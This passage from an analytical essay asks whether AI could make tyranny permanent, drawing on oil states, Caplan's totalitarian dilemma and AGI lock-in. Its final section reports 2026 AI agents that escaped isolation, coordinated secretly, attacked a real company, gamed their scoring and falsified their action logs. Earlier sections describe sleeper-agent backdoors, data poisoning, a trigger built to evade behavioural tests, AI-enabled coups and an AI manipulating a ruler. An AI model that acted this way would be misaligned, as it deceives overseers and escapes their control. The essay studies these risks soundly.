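Even harsh regimes have made concessions to their workers. In June 1962 Soviet soldiers shot strikers in Novocherkassk who were protesting against higher food prices. The leadership crushed the strike but then kept the state price of meat unchanged until 1991, at enormous expense. East Germany lost some 2.7 million people to the West between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and built the Berlin Wall to stop more people from leaving. In 2009 North Korea's government replaced the currency, which wiped out much of the savings of market traders. People were angry and markets emptied, and within months officials relaxed the rules and the prime minister reportedly apologised.

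Countries that depend on oil income are the closest existing test of what happens when a ruler needs his people less. Political scientists call them rentier states because they get much of their income from selling a resource (a rent) instead of taxing citizens. The ruler can use this income to keep taxes low, hand out jobs and pay the army. Krishnarajan finds that resource income helps autocrats survive slumps because it keeps money coming in, pays for repression and makes foreign loans easier to get.

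In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the broader claim that oil blocks democracy. Oil-rich dictatorships might have been dictatorships without oil, so comparing countries with each other proves little. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that growing oil wealth did not generally make countries less democratic.

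In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and agreed with them, but only up to the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger producers. Haber and Menaldo had noted that most resource-rich countries grew more democratic over the long run. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil moved much further in the same direction.

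A plausible explanation for the timing is that a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poor countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began collecting the money themselves. Oil's political effect depended on who received the income, which suggests that AI would do little for a ruler whose country used it while foreign companies took the profits.

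*Oil and autocratic regime survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) also finds that oil prolongs autocracies, but by protecting them from rivals who would set up another dictatorship. It finds no sign that oil makes democratisation less likely. Dictatorships with more oil income spend more on their armed forces, which may deter coups. If this explanation is right, oil helps dictators mainly by paying for soldiers' loyalty, and less by freeing them from the need for taxpayers.

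Oil states also still need some workers. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in the autumn of 1978 cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that by the end of the year, which helped bring down the Shah. Automation could remove the kind of leverage that these few tens of thousands of workers had over the state.

### Whether AI could make planning work

Computers can already do the calculation in Fedorenko's joke without AI. Solving 12 million equations by the standard method takes about 10²¹ arithmetic steps, and the fastest supercomputers, which do more than 10¹⁸ a second, could finish in roughly 20 minutes. AI could also gather much of the scattered knowledge that Hayek described. Payment records, sensors and conversations with customers could show a planning system which machines are idle and which shops have run out of shoes. People's purchases would be more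 reliable evidence than what they say in public, because even those who hide their opinions from the state have to buy food.

Large companies such as Amazon plan on a huge scale, but they do it with prices from the markets around them. A planner for a whole economy would have to work out for itself what everything was worth, including products nobody had yet tried to make. Incentives would improve if AI systems with no bonuses to protect ran the factories. But AI systems trained to reach a target sometimes find ways to score well without doing the job, much as Soviet factories with targets in tonnes made needlessly heavy goods. AI would probably make planning much better than it was in 1980, but it is far more doubtful that planning would beat a market whose firms use the same AI.

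A ruler may not need to know enough to plan a whole economy, because he could leave most of it to private firms, as China does, and plan only the sectors he cares most about.

### Whether rulers would still need citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. That dependence gave governments a reason to build schools and extend rights, and it limited how badly even autocracies could treat people before the system stopped working. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the police, that reason disappears. This could happen without a sudden seizure of power, because each government or company that replaces people with cheaper machines slightly weakens everyone's bargaining position.

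Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, which takes its name from the "resource curse" of oil states. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI will not run out, keeps improving and can replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

An invented example shows how AI differs from oil. Suppose a ruler can spend 30 on schools, clinics and decent wages, and his people produce 100. If he spends only 5, they produce 40. The table shows what he has left, before and after AI makes most human work nearly worthless.

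| | Ruler looks after people | Ruler neglects people |
|---|---|---|
| People's work is valuable | 100 − 30 = 70 | 40 − 5 = 35 |
| AI has made it nearly worthless | 20 − 30 = −10 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

Oil income of 1,000 would add the same amount to every figure, so the ruler would still earn more by looking after people as long as their work was valuable. The ruler's choice changes when the value of that work falls, and oil reduces it far less than AI would. Oil states are therefore a rather mild test of the argument.

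But a ruler with an extra 1,000 from machines could afford to look after everyone. Doing so would leave him only 13 worse off than neglecting them, a little over 1% of his income. Whether he did might depend on how much he feared them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog find that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s.

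*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, overlooks this variation. It wrongly describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Drago and Laine acknowledge that fear of revolt can lead rulers to provide welfare, but they expect surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear. People would then lose both their value as workers and their power to threaten their rulers.

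No longer needing its citizens would therefore increase a tyranny's cruelty more than its lifespan. It would prolong the regime only to the extent that strikes, emigration or lost taxes would otherwise have ended it. It would also let a ruler expel discontented people, whom East Germany needed to keep.

The gains from automation would not automatically reach the ruler. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries that tax wages more heavily than profits. In its main case, automation raises output by 12%, yet the government's deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of output, mostly because income moves from wages to lightly taxed capital. The fiscal pressure is worse if foreigners own the machines. A dictator can change tax law more easily than a parliament can, or seize the firms, but he can't seize a data centre in another country.

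### Chips, energy and ideas

Even a regime with its own AI engineers would need chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have plenty of energy for data centres, but they too needed US permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed state-backed companies in the two countries to buy up to 35,000 each.

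Dependence on imported chips gives foreign governments influence over most dictators, but it gives the dictators' subjects none. Cutting off the supply also works slowly. If a tenth of a regime's remaining chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, about half would still be running after six or seven years. China could hold out much longer because it makes its own chips, though less advanced ones. A large state with its own chip industry, power stations and mines might eventually stop depending on foreign suppliers altogether.

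Dictatorships may also be worse at producing new ideas. Stalin's government banned modern genetics in 1948 because it conflicted with official doctrine, and Soviet biology took decades to recover. In the late 1960s Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's computers rather than design their own. But Soviet physicists did brilliant work under the same system, which fits Caplan's point about prized sectors. Beraja and colleagues, whose study linked facial recognition to less unrest in China, also found that firms with police contracts went on to develop more software for both private customers and the state. Repression can evidently support innovation in the technologies a ruler wants. If AI systems can do research themselves, a ruler could limit free inquiry to a few guarded laboratories.

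### Unrest among displaced workers

Mass unemployment could be dangerous for a ruler until machines have replaced the police as well. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that people never fight back. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

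His examples show that revolt is likely, but they give little reason to think it would succeed. Britain sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and hanged many of them, and the machines stayed in use. In China, more than 30 million workers lost their jobs when the government reformed state industry in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Tens of thousands protested in the north-eastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing in 2002. The government paid some of what it owed them, jailed the organisers and kept power. It was also lucky that a booming private sector was hiring. If AI could do the new work too, there might be no such boom in jobs.

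Displaced workers can riot, but they can't stop production by going on strike. Their best chance would come after AI had taken office jobs but while human police still controlled the streets. Such a period is likely, because robots are much further from replacing a policeman than AI is from replacing a clerk. A ruler would then face educated people with no work, and would have to send police from the same families to disperse them.

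## Defeat and pressure by other states

Other states can still defeat or pressure a regime that no longer needs its people's work. They rarely remove dictators, and foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 unconstitutional exits in Svolik's count, or about one in twenty. But foreign armies helped end several of the harshest regimes, including Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and the Khmer Rouge. Other states can also weaken a dictatorship without fighting it, by growing richer and showing its officials another way to live.

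### Three military defeats

By the end of 1940 Nazi Germany controlled much of Europe. Hitler then took on two enemies he could not beat, invading the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declaring war on the United States that December. Soviet forces destroyed a German army at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43 and pushed west. The Western Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. A month later a group of German officers tried and failed to kill Hitler with a bomb. He killed himself on 30 April 1945, with Soviet troops a few streets away, and Germany surrendered about a week later.

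Fascist Italy fell in two stages. Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943. Within about two weeks, Mussolini's colleagues voted against him and the king dismissed him. When the new government made peace with the Allies in September, German forces occupied much of the country, freed Mussolini and put him in charge of a puppet state in the north. That state lasted until April 1945, when the Allies broke through the German lines and Italian partisans shot Mussolini.

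The Khmer Rouge repeatedly attacked villages across the Vietnamese border, and its purges drove some of its officers to defect to Vietnam. Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978, took the capital, Phnom Penh, on 7 January 1979 and put some of the defectors in power. The Khmer Rouge fought on near the Thai border for almost two decades. Its diplomats kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years because China and the United States opposed Vietnam.

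All three regimes helped to start the wars that destroyed them, so a more cautious dictator might have avoided defeat. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan argues that Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, and that his generals would have preferred one. Franco stayed out of the Second World War and ruled Spain until he died in 1975, which supports this view. However, conquest was central to Nazi ideology, and a dictator whom nobody can restrain is more likely to start a war he can't win.

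### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

Caplan's main argument concerns what happens to a regime that avoids such a war:

1. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders stays committed to it.
2. While freer countries exist, the regime has to keep up with them economically, scientifically and militarily.
3. To keep up, it has to borrow their ideas, so its officials must learn about the outside world.
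4. Those officials see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and they lose faith in their own system. Sooner or later one of them reaches the top and loosens it.
5. The regime can protect its officials' faith by cutting the country off, but then it falls behind until foreigners can remove it at little risk to themselves.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an open regime faces a 2% chance each year that a disillusioned leader will dismantle it. Isolation cuts that risk to 0.5% but adds a risk of foreign conquest that starts at zero and grows by 0.05 percentage points a year. After 30 years, both regimes face the same annual risk, and after 60 years, the isolated regime is no more likely to have survived than the open one. This matches Caplan's view that isolation works for a few generations.

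A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no other states. In the example, it would face only the 0.5% risk, and its expected life would be 200 years instead of the open regime's 50. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better society to compare it with. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states sharing the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could also last, because each would have to keep pace only with other stagnant societies. The danger for them would be a breakaway country that liberalised and made the rest look bad.

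Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These figures imply that he gives a single world government at most about a 20% chance. He expects that such a government would begin democratically, perhaps as regional unions merge or as countries give a common agency power over the environment, but fears that it might decay later. He therefore warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could cause a worse one.

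A reader of Caplan's Econlib post on the chapter points out that dictators justify extraordinary powers by pointing to enemies abroad, and that a world ruler would have none. Such a ruler could still invent traitors at home. Even so, the world government in the example would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, because its leaders could still lose faith for other reasons.

### Soviet and Chinese elites

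The last Soviet leaders fit Caplan's account well. Gorbachev later wrote that his trips to Western Europe in the 1970s had shaken his belief that the Soviet system was superior. Alexander Yakovlev, who did much to shape Gorbachev's policy of openness, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Yeltsin visited an ordinary supermarket near Houston in 1989 and wrote that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people.

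Soviet leaders' fear of another Stalin explains the earlier softening better than comparison with foreign countries does. Stalin's successors began to release prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953, too soon for new contact with the West to have changed their minds.

Chinese leaders drew a different lesson from what they saw abroad. In 1978 a delegation under Vice-Premier Gu Mu toured Western Europe, and Deng rode Japan's high-speed trains and visited a Nissan factory. They concluded that China was far behind and had to adopt foreign technology and markets, but they kept one-party rule. Caplan counts this change as the end of totalitarianism in China. He says ordinary authoritarian regimes have much less to fear from comparison with other countries, because many of them provide a reasonable standard of living. If Pei is right that Xi has brought totalitarianism back, it has returned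 even though China has sent millions of students abroad.

Living in a freer country does not reliably make a ruler less repressive. Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge, became a communist while studying in Paris. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland.

### North Korea's isolation

North Korea has followed the isolation strategy more strictly than almost any other country, and its economy has suffered, as Caplan would expect. Average income in South Korea is now roughly 30 times that in the North. But no neighbour has overwhelmed the regime in 78 years. China protects North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. A poor country can deter an invasion with a few dozen warheads, so it doesn't have to match its rivals in everything.

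The regime also limits who learns from abroad. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency and weapons designs, while most of its people cannot use the global internet. AI might make these limits easier to keep. The regime's scientists could use a model trained on the world's scientific literature to learn much of what once required going abroad, without seeing how people live there.

The communist regime in Albania, which Caplan also calls a hermit state, did not last as long. It broke with China, its last major ally, in 1978, and lost power soon after the commun­ist regimes elsewhere in Eastern Europe. Many Albanians had been watching Italian television despite the country's isolation.

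Older history offers some support for both halves of the dilemma. Japan's Tokugawa rulers closed their country to most foreigners in the 1630s and kept power for more than two centuries. American warships forced them to open it in the 1850s, and the regime fell in 1868. China's Qin dynasty lacked strong rivals after it conquered the last of the competing kingdoms in 221 BC, but rebellions overthrew it about 15 years later.

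### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

In 2026 the United States captured one ruler and joined Israel in killing another. In both countries, people from the old regime were still in charge in early December.

US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over for an interim term of 180 days. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reports that it was unclear what would follow when the term ran out in July. Rodríguez stayed in office, and by late October she was promising elections without giving a date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026).

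The United States now backs a plan for Rodríguez to declare the presidency vacant in 2027 (RTVE, *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027*, 2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects a new Supreme Court by mid-December and a new electoral council soon after (The Rio Times, *Rubio Sees New Venezuela Court by December*, 2026). But 17 current justices are seeking to stay on the court, and the UN has warned of bias in the selection (Elia, *La ONU alerta de sesgos al renovar el Supremo de Venezuela*, 2026). So the regime has outlasted Maduro, although the United States now has strong influence over what replaces it.

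In Iran, the strikes of 28 February killed Ali Khamenei and senior commanders. His son and successor, Mojtaba, was reportedly injured in the same attack. By late October he had not appeared in public and communicated only in writing, according to Naharnet's *Iran says supreme leader met with security chief over Hormuz* (2026). The Straits Times' *Iran’s supreme leader says he approved deal as US lifts ports blockade* (2026) reports that he approved a deal in June to end the war, but the deal did not hold. A rogue attack on merchant ships exposed a power struggle in Tehran and revived the hard-liners, according to ynet's *Shadowy Iran security chief resurfaces to sabotage US deal* (2026). By late November US forces were again blockading Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

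Outside pressure may be delaying a revolt in Iran. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian regime collapse unlikely during war even amid food shortage, expert says*, the Israeli researcher Danny Citrinowicz says food is running short but does not expect Iranians to protest while the military threat lasts. He thinks the regime would slaughter protesters, as it did in January. Mina (2026) cautions in *Survival Is Not Strength* that a regime can survive a war without becoming stronger or more legitimate.

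Airstrikes and raids can remove a ruler and his commanders, but insiders can take their place, even if AI made such attacks faster or more accurate. In Germany and Cambodia, by contrast, invading armies occupied the capital and replaced the whole government. The United States and Israel have relied mainly on airstrikes and a blockade in Iran, and US forces did not occupy Venezuela after the raid. If robots reduced the number of soldiers killed in an occupation, powerful states might attempt occupations more often. That would make weaker tyrannies less secure, even if AI strengthened their police.

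### Whether AI could give one state world dominance

80,000 Hours roughly estimates the risk of permanent totalitarianism over the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

If AI sped up research, a country with a modest lead could gain a decisive advantage. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems begin to make ten years of ordinary progress every year. When its rivals reached the same point six months later, it would be five years ahead of them. It might use that lead to develop better weapons and sabotage their AI projects. 80,000 Hours points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American precision weapons and computing overwhelmed Iraq's army. It adds that a state with such an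 advantage could win by threats alone, then monitor everyone else's technology to prevent a challenge.

Caplan doubts that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep its lead long enough to subdue the rest, as Nick Bostrom suggests it might. In a footnote to his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he argues that modern communications would spread the discovery before the country could remake world politics. The atomic bomb is an encouraging precedent, since the United States was the only country to have it for just four years, until Soviet scientists, with help from spies, tested their own in 1949.

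But that precedent has limits. America had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and did not want to rule the world, while a tyrant with better weapons might not have waited. Spies can copy an AI model more easily than a uranium plant, but a stolen model has limited use without enough chips to run it. And four years might be plenty of time if AI made progress several times faster.

### Nuclear deterrence

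A country that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons is very hard to conquer, even for a far more advanced enemy. To disarm it, the attacker would have to find almost all its weapons at once. Suppose the defender has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker's AI has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 35%. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives, with perhaps dozens of warheads.

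A large enough lead in AI might overcome this. AI could help an attacker track submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down missiles, or disrupt the systems that transmit launch orders. But the attacker could not test its plan in advance, and a single submarine it failed to find could destroy many of its cities. Defenders can also use AI to hide their weapons better, even if their AI systems are somewhat older.

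Deterrence would be less effective against a state that outgrew its rivals economically. Suppose a country with 20% of world output used AI to grow by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would produce half the world's output after about six years and 90% after about 15, without attacking anyone. Its rivals could threaten war to stop it, but they would have to risk their own destruction over factories and data centres, so they might prefer sabotage or a deal. Growth on this scale would still need energy and raw materials, and it would take years, which would give other countries a chance to copy the technology.

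### Tyranny in a single country

Permanent tyranny may not require world dominance. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which "one country is lost". In this case, a government entrenches itself at home using AI that it may have bought or stolen. 80,000 Hours suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Its 0.3% estimate counts only scenarios in which a regime gains a decisive advantage over rivals, so it seems to leave this case out.

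Foreign states removed sixteen autocratic leaders in roughly 4,600 years of combined autocratic rule, a rate of about 0.35% a year. This rate is approximate because the counts of removals and years come from different data sets, and because some regimes survive the loss of a leader. If foreign removal were the only danger left, a tyranny would have about a 70% chance of lasting a century and a 3% chance of lasting 1,000 years. It could outlive several generations of its subjects without dominating other states, but it would probably not be permanent.

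Nuclear weapons could lower the risk further. No foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. But the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons have held them for a combined total of only about 500 years. If the yearly risk of overthrow were 0.6%, there would still have been a 5% chance of no overthrow in that time. The record is therefore too short to show that the yearly risk is below 0.07%, the level a regime would need for an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

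Nuclear weapons also don't prevent the comparison with freer countries that worried Caplan. Even if a tyranny deterred every invasion, freer countries could still shelter its exiles, broadcast to its people and impress its officials. To avoid this influence, it would have to control what its future leaders learned, or rely on leaders that could not be swayed by foreign examples.

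## Whether AI systems would keep serving a ruler's aims

A ruler could train AI systems to pursue his aims and put them in charge of the police, the army and eventually the choice of his successors. These systems might be leaders that no foreign example could sway. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that such systems could keep serving the same aims for millions of years. Lock-in means that some important feature of the long-term future has become very unlikely to change.

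They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three steps:

1. Digital storage can preserve aims without loss, however complicated they are.
2. With enough investment, people could build AI-run institutions that pursue those aims competently and faithfully.
3. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could prevent anyone from disrupting it.

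The aims that AI systems serve might be to make decisions democratically, to honour a particular religion or to do whatever a certain group of people would have wanted, but they could equally be to carry out a tyrant's wishes.

### Storing aims and acting on them

Writing preserves a ruler's words, but a stored AI system could also answer questions about what the ruler would have thought of a new problem. A whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a person's brain, could do the same if anyone learned to make one.

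Stored data decays, but a few copies are enough to correct almost all the errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit, and the errors are independent, the chance that most of the copies are wrong about that bit is roughly three in a trillion. If the copies are kept on different continents, an earthquake or a fire would not destroy them all.

Storing a ruler's aims is therefore easier than keeping an AI system's aims fixed as it learns. A system that governs has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its aims even if the hardware never makes a mistake, a problem called value drift. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, with no separate list of goals that learning leaves untouched. If AI systems are similar, new experience could occasionally shift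 what they pursue.

An institution could limit how far an AI's aims drift during a long project. Suppose an AI needs months to design a weapon. Copies that had spent much less time on the project would have to approve each new design, and other copies would test the AI's loyalty in simulated crises. Inspectors would check its internal computations for suspicious reasoning. When the work was finished, the institution would reset the AI to an earlier state that it had already tested.

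For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted. The table shows how the chance of a corrupt majority depends on how much of that risk comes from a flaw all the copies share.

| Copies voting | No shared flaws | A tenth of the risk is shared | All of the risk is shared |
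|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Voting among copies of a model works extremely well against independent errors but not at all against shared ones. Shared flaws are probably the greater danger, because the copies have the same training. If the institution faced a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of a shared failure that would end its loyalty, it would have only a 37% chance of staying loyal for 1,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only against drift that is effectively random. For other kinds of drift, they rely on supervision, testing and, if a subject keeps causing trouble, barring the systems from thinking about it. In the extreme, an institution could stop all progress in philosophy, or even in technology.

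### Why dominance matters

An institution that dominated the world could be slow and wasteful without being overtaken by rivals. It could take years to examine each AI system and ban any rival system that was faster but less trustworthy. A tyranny in a single country could not do this so easily. If it constantly reset its systems and forbade them to explore new ideas, it would risk falling behind countries that did neither, much as Caplan expects an isolated totalitarian state to fall behind.

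Surveillance would also be affordable for a dominant institution. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people day and night would have cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less computing power might be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

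Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Asteroids and volcanoes endanger humanity mostly by filling the air with dust that kills crops, which machines running on nuclear power would not need. Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the only outside danger that a dominant institution might be unable to handle, and they expect no contact for billions of years.

### How confident they are

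Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems would pursue the stored aims faithfully, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution that wanted to could practically eliminate internal drift. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. They put the probability that stability is feasible for trillions of years at 20% or more.

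These judgements are about what is possible, and they are little guide to what will happen. Perhaps hardly anyone would choose to build an institution they could not change later. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that stability would be possible as soon as AGI existed, or that it would necessarily take great effort. The world's values might become stable on their own once people stopped ageing and had no major technologies left to invent.

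For this question, the largest gap is between aligning an AI system in principle and aligning one in practice. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with plenty of time to align its systems, which a ruler who is racing rivals or afraid of his generals would not have.

### Reaching permanence in stages

A ruler would not need perfect control at the start. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure themselves for another 20, and then use those 20 to gain another 40.

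If a regime had a 90% chance of surviving each decade, a figure invented for illustration, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000. If instead each period of security were twice as long as the last, starting with a decade, and the regime still had a 90% chance of surviving each one, it would pass 1,000 years in the seventh period. Its chance of surviving all seven would be 48%. However, the protection of past regimes has usually weakened with age, as when the heirs of revolutionary founders lost their unity. The doubling would happen only if AI improved the regime's defences faster than new weaknesses appeared.

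MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to closely imitate him, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, MacAskill argues, such a regime could last indefinitely. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that people's aims are partly about themselves, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin might purge one another if each wanted to rule alone. A ruler would therefore be safer with AI systems that wanted to keep him in power than with copies that wanted power for themselves.

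MacAskill adds that a future dictator might be able to design his subjects as well as his servants. If most of the population were AI systems built to approve of him, he could stop watching them, and his dictatorship would no longer need to be totalitarian.

### Hidden loyalties

Whoever trains a ruler's AI systems, whether a company, a ministry or a foreign supplier, could make them secretly loyal to someone else.

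Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups describes how such a loyalty could spread. In its scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a next generation that is secretly loyal to him. Each generation then builds the next until their descendants run the army, and no other human needs to know about the loyalty. Government officials or foreign spies could try the same thing, but Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger. Their technical lead could also prevent outside inspectors from finding the hidden loyalty.

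Researchers have already built simple AI models with hidden triggers. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Other Anthropic researchers then found that a simple check of the models' internal activity could detect almost every case in which they were about to misbehave. This is encouraging for inspectors, but the researchers were looking for a flaw that their colleagues had planted, and a spy would try harder to hide one.

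Some triggers could defeat any test of behaviour alone. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A model could store the product and behave perfectly until somebody typed in the two primes. Inspectors who did not know the primes could run billions of tests without setting off the trigger. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem for AI systems that might hide bad intentions of their own, but a human traitor could use such a trigger equally well. They propose supervising a system closely whenever it receives an input unlike any before, and examining its internal workings.

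A saboteur might need to change only a little of the training data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to make models dishonest in other areas too. General dishonesty is much cruder than loyalty to a particular person, and a ruler would be more likely to notice it. But the result suggests he would have to guard almost the whole training process.

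### Control over retraining

Even an AI system that served a ruler's aims at first could later be made to serve someone else's. Somebody has to be able to correct the system when it makes mistakes, and whoever can correct it can also redirect it. A ruler could forbid all retraining, but then he couldn't fix any flaw he discovered later.

Resetting systems creates a similar weakness. If every AI policeman were regularly reset to a trusted master copy, a plotter who altered that copy would control the whole police force after the next reset. The ruler could keep the master copy in many places and compare the versions, so that a change to only one would be noticed. But he would still need a procedure for approving genuine updates, and plotters could try to take control of that procedure.

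The systems would also need to recognise the ruler. AI can already imitate faces and voices, so he might prove his identity with a secret digital key. The systems would then obey anyone who had the key, such as an aide who took it while he was in a coma. If they were designed to obey whoever held his office, they might obey the leader of a successful coup.

Stealing a copy of the ruler's AI is dangerous even if the thief cannot alter the originals. A foreign intelligence service could test the copy in thousands of simulated situations, much as the ruler's own inspectors do, to find false orders it would obey. Anything that fooled the copy would probably fool the originals. Among the threats to a dominant institution, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised but not if it were spread out.

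### Harari on manipulating an autocrat

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators have particular reason to fear AI, because an AI system might be able to take control of a dictatorship by manipulating only one distrustful ruler. To take control of a democracy, it would have to get past legislators, judges, journalists and local governments.

Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control much of the information that reached him. He also imagines a security algorithm waking a dictator to report that his defence minister is planning to kill him. If the dictator ignores the warning, he may be murdered, but if he believes it and has the minister killed, the algorithm is effectively choosing who governs.

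Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of deceiving any one person about a plot. It would have a 20% chance of getting a sole ruler to act, but only a 0.8% chance of getting three officials to agree if each investigated separately. If all three relied on the same AI system for their information, the chance could return to 20%. Harari's argument is therefore strongest as a warning against depending on one source of information. A democracy whose judges, ministers and journalists all consulted the same model would lose much of its advantage over a dictatorship.

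A dictator could also protect himself. Tiberius eventually turned on Sejanus and had him executed in AD 31. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius acted after his sister-in-law sent him a warning by a trusted messenger. A modern ruler could keep separate AI systems from different developers, along with a few human advisers. He would have to decide whom to believe when they disagreed, and he would get little honest help with that if everyone feared him.

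### How AI agents behaved in 2026

None of these dangers requires an AI system to misbehave on its own, but recent systems sometimes have. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing this.

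Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to trick the scoring system into passing them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents took part even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

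Several of the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* depend on keeping copies of an AI separate, but agents that can communicate secretly might coordinate their votes or warn one another about tests. Resetting agents might not help either, because agents had left information on the board for others to use. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that set up the board passed its work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

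The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to govern anyone. A careful ruler could fix some of the causes of their behavior, such as broken tasks and poorly isolated computers. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the exact figures are less certain than the main finding that the agents cooperated without permission.

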